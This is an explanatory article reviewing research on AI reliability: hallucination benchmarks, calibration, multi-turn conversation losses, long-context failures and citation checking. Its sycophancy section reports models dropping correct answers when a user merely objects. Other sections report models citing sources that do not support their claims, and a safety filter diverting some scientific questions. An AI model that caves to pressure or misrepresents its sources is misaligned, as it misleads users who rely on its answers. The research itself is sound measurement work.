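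The Claude scores describe the product a customer would use, which is not always a single model. Anthropic's system can pass a question to another model if its safety filters flag the question. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

### Does the highest net score mean the best model?

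In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, and that weighting can't suit everybody. A programmer who runs the code straight away loses a minute to a wrong answer, but a pharmacist who acts on a wrong dose could harm a patient.

Changing the penalty changes the ranking. If a wrong answer costs L points, Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22L and Carbon about 59 − 5L. (The table uses unrounded figures for Carbon.)

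| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (the net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The two models score equally if the penalty for a wrong answer is slightly more than half the credit for a right one. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty is smaller. Carbon is better if it is larger, and its lead grows quickly as the penalty rises. On these figures, both models would score about 72 on SimpleQA's summary measure, the F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

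This calculation assumes that the models behave the same way under any penalty. They might not, since Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini guessed more or less often depending on the scoring rule it was given. A user who tells Fable 5.1 that errors carry a heavy penalty may get more abstentions than the table implies.

In its own overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, rather than relying on the net score.

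The best model also depends on the field. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Those models are out of date, but a lawyer or an engineer still has reason to check the scores for their own field before the overall ranking.

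### Measuring stated confidence

An abstention tells the user only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold. A number tells them more, if it is accurate. To test this, researchers ask the model to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

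$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and conf_b is the group's average stated confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points, and with only one group of answers, that is also the calibration error. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are right, the second gap is 5 points, and the calibration error over all 200 answers is (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5 points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Here that would give about 21.5 points.

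A low calibration error doesn't make confidence figures useful for identifying wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its figures don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

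Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured both for twelve models on 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics and science. The models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, are about a year older than the current ones. Each model did the task, then rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had taken and its ability to do it.

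Small and large models alike gave confidence ratings that were persistently too high. For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted which answers were wrong better than confidence ratings did. Using the best scale for each model improved discrimination between right and wrong answers by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. The researchers treat the effort rating as a signal that happens to predict errors, and don't claim that a model really senses effort. On tasks that depended mainly on recalling facts, confidence and ability ratings were more informative than effort ratings, so confidence ratings may be more useful for factual lookups than for long derivations.

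### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known figures on overconfidence come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities that experts wrote to be about as hard as closed academic questions can get. In the exam's 2025 paper, Phan and colleagues reported that the best model got 8% of the full set right. Every model they tested had a root-mean-square calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, above 70%. With so few right answers, the models must typically have stated very high confidence in wrong ones.

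These figures exaggerate how overconfident the models were in general, because the organisers had tried each question on leading models and kept only those the models got wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 100 questions at 90% confidence will get about 10 wrong, and it would look very overconfident if judged on those 10 alone. The results still show that the models' stated confidence gave little warning of errors on questions that were hard for models. Specialists ask many such questions, but their questions haven't been filtered to keep only those that models fail.

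Scores have risen fast since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools.

The organisers have since refined the exam into HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In Artificial Analysis's October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right without tools. On the knowledge questions, Claude Opus 5.5 got 58% and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. The lower knowledge scores fit the theory that rare facts are the hardest part.

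The official instructions for HLE-Diamond still ask for a confidence score with each answer, but Artificial Analysis reports accuracy results. The calibration figures from 2025 are a poor guide to how well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, because the models tested then got at most about one question in twelve right.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They developed its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested got between 96% and 98% right on a single try.

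The researchers then counted a question as passed only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and close variants. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score for getting questions right every time was 92.4%, achieved by a model from one of Google's competitors.

The scores dropped by about 11 points because the models sometimes got a question right and at other times got the same question, or a near copy, wrong. If they had failed the same few questions every time, their scores would have stayed near 97%. A user who gets one good answer therefore knows less than they might think about how the model will answer next time.

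Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score barely changed, which is why Artificial Analysis runs the test only once per model. But the net score can stay the same while individual wrong answers change, because a new error on one question can offset a correction on another.

*Humanity's First Exam* is less informative about in-depth technical text. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with written ones. These results are more worrying for a user who uploads a circuit diagram or a chart than for one who types a question about tax law.

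### What a short answer leaves out

AA-Omniscience tests models without the search tools that many people now use, so its error rates are probably higher than those people would see on the same questions. The test is still relevant to them because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve material on the wrong subject.

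A test that marks a single fact also can't show what a longer answer leaves out. GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a question-and-answer test in the company's separate index for coding agents. The company attributed the drop to GPT-6.2 Sol omitting key facts more often. Even if every statement in such a reply is true, the omission could lead the reader to make a mistake.

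Each test question gives everything needed to identify one answer, down to the software's version number, in a single message. Someone with a real problem may not know that the version matters, and may mention it only after the first answer has failed.

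## Simulated conversations: how models lose track of what was said

Researchers measure how much accuracy a chat model loses when details arrive late. They give the model a request with a known answer, once in a single message and once spread over several. Both versions contain the same information, so a difference in the scores should come from how the model received it.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2026.

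### One request in five messages

One of the requests is a school arithmetic problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? The researchers cut the problem into five pieces, which the user sends one at a time:

1. How long will it be until Jay is ready for the fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
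3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

After the fourth message, the answer appears to be 60/20 = 3 hours. The fifth message introduces melting, which removes 8 snowballs an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 60/12 = 5 hours. A model that has already answered "3 hours" must drop that answer and recalculate. If it guessed a target before the user gave one, it must drop that wrong number too.

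GPT-4o generated a proposed split of each request into pieces, and two of the researchers reviewed every result. The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order. The set had 600 requests of six kinds: writing a Python function, writing a database query, producing the right commands for a piece of software, solving a school mathematics problem, captioning a table, and summarising about twenty documents with citations.

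In most of the tasks, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best, and puts it into natural words. If the chat model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user can reply with the fourth piece. Whenever the chat model offers a full answer, a program scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The chat model therefore often gets several attempts, but nobody tells it that more information is coming. The researchers read 200 conversations and found that mistakes by the simulation affected the result in only about 2% of them.

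### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Chat models can answer the same request differently each time, so the researchers ran every request ten times in each format. Let S₁ to S_N be the scores from N runs of one request, each between 0 and 100. The researchers calculated three numbers from them:

$$\overline{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

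The first is average performance. The second, aptitude, is roughly the score on a good run. The third, unreliability, is the gap between a good run and a bad run on the same request.

Suppose two models both average 60. One solves six requests out of ten every time and never solves the other four. Averaged over the requests, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves each request in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A user of the second model can never be sure that it will solve a request, even one it has solved before.

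All 15 models did worse when the information came piece by piece. Average performance was 39% lower than with a single message. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, and the gap between good and bad runs on the same request averaged about 50 points. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, had these average scores:

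| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| Database query | 93 | 87 | 46 |
| Software commands | 95 | 99 | 63 |
| School mathematics | 92 | 90 | 71 |
| Table caption | 55 | 54 | 29 |
| Summary with citations | 27 | 27 | 13 |

The middle column is a control in which the model got all the pieces of the request at once, as a list. If cutting up the request had lost or garbled some of it, scores would have dropped here too. Across the 15 models, performance with the list was 95% of performance on the original request. This figure is inflated because the researchers had already removed requests on which models did much worse with the list in a trial run. But on the requests they kept, models still did much worse in the conversation than with the list, and rewording can't explain that drop.

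The finding that models become unreliable rather than less able depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. Aptitude is the 90th percentile score, which stays at 100 as long as at least two of ten runs succeed. A model that goes from ten successes to three therefore loses no aptitude, and the whole decline counts as unreliability. The figures do show that most models could still solve most of the requests on some of their runs.

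### What goes wrong during the conversation

Laban and colleagues suggest four causes, one of which is that models answer too early. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model first offered an answer in the opening fifth, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth.

Models also patch their earlier answers instead of starting again. By the end of a split conversation, answers were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message, and even the correct programs were 27% longer. A third suggested cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations were to the last batch and only 8% to the second or third. On five of the six tasks, conversations with longer replies ended with lower scores. Long replies may contain more assumptions that the model later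 treats as facts.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that early or long answers cause the failures. A model may answer early mainly when a request looks complete but isn't.

The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was to repeat what the user had said. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 with the original request and 59 when the user gave one piece of it per message. The average rose to 65 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and to 77 when the user restated everything in one extra message at the end, although a real user seldom knows which message will be the last. Both kinds of repetition eventually gave GPT-4o all the facts in one message, but it still scored below the 91 it got when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. This suggests that its own earlier replies were part of the problem.

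The other remedy was to reduce the randomness in how the software picks each token. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on the original requests fell from 18 points to 3. In split conversations it fell only from 41 to 32, and GPT-4o-mini's unreliability didn't fall at all. Even the lowest setting leaves some variation in practice, and a difference of one token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

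Splitting a task did no harm when each piece was a small, separate task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents about as well when given two sentences at a time as when given the whole document at once. Performance suffers when a late detail changes the whole answer, as it can when diagnosing a fault or reading a contract.

### Are the conversations too artificial?

Few people would explain a snowball problem in five messages, so Laban and colleagues tested whether splitting requests so finely caused the losses. They divided each of 31 requests into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

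Automatic splitting can still produce odd conversations. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people checked a similar set of 504 generated conversations and found that details labelled essential often only confirmed what anyone would have assumed, which made an early answer reasonable. Repairs and deletions left 423 conversations. The second snowball piece, about Jay's sister, is also unnecessary for the answer. Such defects make it harder to judge when a model should have waited, but they matter less for judging whether its final answer is right.

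The simulated user is also unrealistic because it always supplies every detail and never gives up or changes its mind. Laban and colleagues therefore think real conversations go worse than their simulations. But a real user can also spot a wrong assumption and correct it, so it's unclear from the simulations whether 39% is too high or too low for ordinary use.

All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the same test, run in September 2026 on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the request arrived one piece per message. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna's score fell by 0.137, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and the older GPT-4o's by 0.193. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest drop. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that trouble with instructions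 spread over several turns has weakened but not gone away. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. It also capped replies at 1,000 tokens, which may have held the newer models back.

### Changing what the model said earlier

Li and colleagues then tested directly whether a model's own replies were causing the problem. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and left the user's messages unchanged. They then had the model write its final reply again.

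Over 2,973 conversations, the change raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, it turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. It helped most with software commands. It made results worse for Python functions, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. It also made results worse for one of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2.

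Deleting the replies also made the context shorter, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the long and short replacements gave almost the same benefit (0.068 and 0.069), so the improvement came from removing the content of the earlier replies rather than from shortening the context.

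To find out which replies mattered, the researchers chose 237 conversations in which a model had done well on the complete request but badly on the split one. They neutralised one earlier reply at a time and had the model redo everything after it. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. On average, 32% of the edits within a conversation helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% made the result worse.

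The 63.7% isn't the share of failures caused by a bad earlier reply, because each conversation had about six edits, and so about six chances to improve, and some failures would have turned into successes on any second attempt. When the researchers repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 went in the same direction all three times. The method also works only in hindsight, since nobody knows which reply to remove until the model has tried again without it.

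### Conversations with search

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested whether giving models access to documents would prevent the loss. The study used 750 questions that require several linked facts. One piece of a question might describe a series that "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", so the model must identify the actor before continuing. Ten models answered from memory and with seven retrieval methods, which find relevant passages and add them to the context. In total, the study ran 1.5 million simulated conversations.

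Retrieval raised scores, but models still did worse when the user gave the question one piece per message than when they received the original question. Scores were 11.7% lower when the search used everything the user had said so far and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest message. With the search that used everything, unreliability rose by 47%, while scores on good runs fell by only 1.9 points out of 100.

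Part of the loss came from the search. A traditional keyword search did about 12 points worse when it got the pieces as a list instead of the original question, because the rewording changed which passages it found. But even when the search found every necessary passage in both formats, the conversations scored 11.6 points lower.

Repeating the user's earlier messages worked better here than in the original experiment. It could restore the full score for retrieval methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, but it helped the others only partly. The drop in score also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores, lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, lost only 0.7.

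### Follow-up questions from real patients

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, used real patients' questions instead of a simulated user. They collected conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients' questions, and had five models answer the same questions in order. GPT-4o marked each answer by comparing it with the professional's. In 238 conversations, GPT-5 averaged 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 72 to 47.

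A control suggests that this decline has a different cause from the loss in the simulated conversations, although the two look similar. The researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the ones the patients had actually received. If the models' own mistakes had caused the decline, their scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59 to 50, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are mostly harder in themselves.

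The control also has weaknesses. The professionals' replies averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5. A model with short replies in its context may write short ones too and leave out safety advice that the marking scheme requires. The patients were also responding to a person rather than the model, so their follow-ups may not fit what the model had said.

GPT-5 was wrong 39% of the time after a wrong answer and 6% of the time after a correct one. That could mean one error leads to another within a conversation, or only that some patients have harder problems throughout. Unless the model is also tested with the same information in a single message, a falling score doesn't show that it lost track of what was said.

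*MedBench v5* by Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) uses a design closer to the snowball problem. In some of its clinical cases, laboratory or imaging results arrive only in later messages. In others, the researchers left out evidence or inserted a contradiction. These changes mainly affected how well models detected contradictions and updated their diagnosis. The evidence given for the final conclusion could still look sound, so a doctor who read only the conclusion might miss the problem.

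### Training models to wait

A model that can solve a request given in one message already has the ability it needs, so training might teach it to do the same in a conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this on five open models from four families. They first trained each model on sample conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details and answers only when it has them all.

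In the second stage, the model acts as its own teacher. One copy gets all the pieces in a single message, while the other gets them one at a time and writes its own replies along the way. Training then moves the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the first copy's. This doesn't require a stronger model, which would be hard to find because leading models have the same weakness.

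The researchers measured how much of the gap the training closed:

$$R = \frac{\text{split score after training} - \text{split score before}}{\text{single-message score before} - \text{split score before}}$$

On mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 89.4 with all the pieces in one message and 61.2 with one per message. Training raised the second score to 82.4, which closed 75% of the gap (R = 21.2/28.2). Llama 3.1 8B went from 44.7 to 55.6 after the first stage of training and to 71.7 after all of it, which closed the whole gap. The other three models closed a share of the gap between Phi-4's and Llama's, or matched Llama. Methods that left the model unchanged, such as instructing it to wait until it had all the information, helped little and sometimes made results worse.

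With a little further training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and software commands. But the models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and the mathematics test had only about 100 problems. The smallest model got worse at answering single messages. The simulated user was as cooperative as in the original experiment, though one model also held up in a brief trial where the user gave false values and later corrected them. *MAIGO* (2026) describes another method in which a model learns from itself, using conversations with a cleaned-up history.

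Chat models that wait for clarification before answering are probably easier to build than to sell. Users usually get an immediate answer to a vague question today, and may not welcome a question in return.

### Long inputs

A model can also miss information because of what surrounds it in a long context. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models retrieved facts from the middle of a long text less accurately than facts near the beginning or end. For *Context Rot* (2025), Hong and colleagues at Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 leading models. Performance declined well before the models reached their stated context limits, according to a summary in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026).

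Queen and Zou found that newer models have largely overcome the weakness in the middle. Long tasks still cause trouble, however. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four flagship models on searches that take many steps. The models gave up or offered uncertain, wrong answers long before they reached their context limits. Techniques that trimmed the context helped by keeping the models searching.

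Recent experiments suggest that length is often not the main problem. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well five small open models could find a fact in a text, varying what else the text contained. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens of neutral text made no difference, but a few sentences that contradicted the fact eliminated most of its accuracy. The study also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its context when it computes the next token. Over 126,473 trials, attention to the relevant passage explained 35% to 58% of the variation in losses, while length explained 2% to 8%.

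Hiding text from a model's attention seems to have caused much of the accuracy loss in an earlier experiment on input length, at least when the task is to find a fact. The researchers hid the extra text but kept the other words in their original positions, so the drop in accuracy seemed to show that length does harm by itself. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the identical text visible did not lower it.

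These models are far smaller than those behind the main chat products, and finding a fact is simpler than working through a technical problem. But the result fits what Li and colleagues found when they replaced earlier replies with neutral text of the same length. In the snowball problem, the early answer of 3 hours competes with the correct one, and a false citation from an earlier reply could do the same.

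*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents making up to 32 decisions in a row succeeded less often as the number of steps that depended on one another increased. Success fell at about the same rate when all the steps were in one prompt, so spreading the work over several turns was not the cause. Padding the context with extra text did not make the decline steeper, but cutting the context did. An application that deletes old messages to save money may therefore remove something the model still needs.

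### When the user says the answer is wrong

A user can also make a model abandon a correct answer by objecting to it. Researchers usually test this by asking a question, replying with something like "Are you sure?", and seeing whether the model changes its answer. They call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user without good reason.

Queen and Zou found that recent models have largely stopped giving up correct answers in this way. Small models often still do. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of the cases where they had first been right. Under the same pressure, they corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their initially wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) also reports that challenges without new information made models drop right answers but did not correct wrong ones.

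*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows that the result can depend on how much the model may write before it answers again. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, without giving a reason, that the answer seemed wrong. With replies of at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points with short replies, which could be chance, and rose by 5.7 points with long ones.

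Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a was 0.66, so the change in accuracy was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057. Accuracy rises only if a is below c/(c + k), which is 0.76 here. A model with the same two rates that was initially right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points when challenged. However, the rates vary with the questions. On an easier set, the same model started at 86% and still gained accuracy, because it abandoned fewer correct answers and corrected more wrong ones.

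The tone of the new reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo 2 7B opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. High confidence did not always prevent a model from abandoning a correct answer, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of those to which it had initially given a probability of at least 90%.

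*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides detailed figures for the leading models, but mostly about moral judgements. Huang and Zhang showed eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google short descriptions of someone's conduct and asked whether it was wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the verdict without offering another. The researchers compared the results with a version in which the user only asked for the answer again, since models sometimes change their answers without pressure.

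A fairly confident opposite opinion raised the share of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and by 26 for Claude Sonnet 5. A mild challenge had little effect on either (5 and 4 points), but it raised the share by 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither kind of pressure raised it for Claude Opus 5. A model's resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore almost useless for predicting its resistance to the other. Models were also much easier to sway on cases where their verdicts varied when they were asked repeatedly.

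None of those changes counts as an error, because the researchers did not treat any verdict as correct. They also ran an arithmetic test, which had right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any calculation. Someone who challenges an answer can check whether the reply shows the work behind any change.

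Making models more stubborn solves only part of the problem, because it can also stop them from correcting their mistakes. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning correct answers when it had to answer at once, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same trade-off when the user supplies real evidence. A model that holds firm against an empty "Are you sure?" still has to change its answer when new facts require it.

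## Checking long answers against their cited sources

Most replies to specialist questions have no single final answer that a program can mark. A page on treating a disease may contain thirty statements, and two good doctors would write different pages. Researchers grade such a page by splitting it into separate claims and checking each one. If the model cites a source for a claim, they can also check whether the source supports it.

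*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced the test. The checking program extracts the claim and its citation from the reply, then looks for the paper. The reference passes because the paper exists and the citation details are correct. The program then compares the claim with the paper's text. The content fails because SimpleQA's designers wanted questions whose answers would not change over time, which is nearly the opposite of what the model wrote. Someone who only clicked the link would have missed the error, because the paper is real and on the right subject.

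### From search snippets to full texts

Splitting an answer into claims is an older step than reading its cited sources. In 2023 Min and colleagues published FActScore, which breaks a long answer into "atomic" facts, small enough to verify one by one. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024, along with a set of test questions called LongFact. For each claim, SAFE has a language model write a Google query, look at the results and write another. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

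SAFE reads only the snippets on the search results page. These are often enough to check a fact from an encyclopedia, but the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table, a footnote or the middle of a PDF. In one reply that Fan and colleagues checked, a model cited a 2016 review of leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) for a claim about their part in a rare particle decay. The review does discuss this, but the snippets showed only that it was a general one, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported. A vague snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

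The older tests have also become easy. On LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI measured hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its models when they could browse the web. Without browsing, the rates for seven models ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%, and the best were close to 1%. The web covers most of LongFact's topics well.

### The design of HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, to be harder. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research products. A language model wrote the medical questions from clinical guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had 5 to 30 citations and half had more than 1,000. One of the coding questions asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip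 protocol (a way for computers in a cluster to pass on updates).

After the model's first reply, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in turn, so each conversation has three replies. In the three fields other than coding, the judge looks up the cited sources. It can search up to five times per claim, opening a few web pages and PDFs each time, and then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It judges the reference and the content separately, and the claim counts as a hallucination if either fails. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that count as hallucinations.

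To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the 250 questions in each of these fields and took up to five claims from every reply, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field for each model.

Coding replies are checked differently because programs seldom cite sources. The judge looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function pandas doesn't have. One invented function is enough to fail the whole reply. The coding figures are therefore shares of replies, while the other figures are shares of claims. The average in the last row combines the two.

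| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Most of the benefit from search came in research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in coding, where the rates rose by 2 or 3 points, which could be chance. Smaller models without search had higher rates, with GPT-5-nano the highest at an average of 85.1%.

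All of these models came out in 2025, and several generations have followed. Queen and Zou found that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely invent a citation, so a rerun today would probably find fewer reference failures, though changes in content failures are harder to predict.

### What web search fixed

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap, because a claim whose source doesn't exist normally fails on content as well. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

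| Model, research questions | Source missing or misidentified | Source real, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search nearly eliminated missing sources for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but it had almost no effect on how often GPT-5.2's claims went beyond what their cited sources contained. With search on, this happened in about half of the claims for which GPT-5.2 cited a real source, compared with about a quarter for Opus 4.5.

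Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources is one reason for the difference. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers it had not read. If so, Opus 4.5 scored better partly because it chose easier sources. A specialist may not prefer an encyclopedia article that supports a claim to a paper that only half supports it.

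Reasoning before answering also helped, up to a point. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The effort setting made almost no difference for Opus 4.5. At higher effort, both models wrote more detailed replies and cited more sources (GPT-5.2 went from 647 different references to 920), which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

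### Later replies and obscure subjects

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first reply to the third. Fan and colleagues attributed this to models building on their own mistakes, since the same incorrect citations often reappeared. But their counts show that only a small share were repeated. On the research questions, 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first replies (20%) appeared again later, compared with 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus 4.5.

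Another explanation is that the later questions were harder, as Munnangi and Savage concluded about patients' follow-up questions. HalluHard has no control that could separate the two explanations.

The rate fell over the course of coding conversations, which suggests that the questions do matter. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or one bug, which left less room for fabrication.

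In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions. Some were about real artworks by lesser-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others used the same wording to ask about invented artworks and papers. Models mostly recognised that they knew nothing about the invented items and abstained more often, but they were more likely to guess about the real ones.

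This fits the mechanism Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since an obscure paper may be just familiar enough to suppress a refusal. A tester who uses only made-up names to see whether a model admits ignorance will therefore overestimate how often it does.

### How good is the automatic judge?

A language model, GPT-5-mini, makes the judgements in HalluHard, so its errors affect every figure above. To measure these errors, two postgraduate students checked by hand more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. It took them around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

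| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
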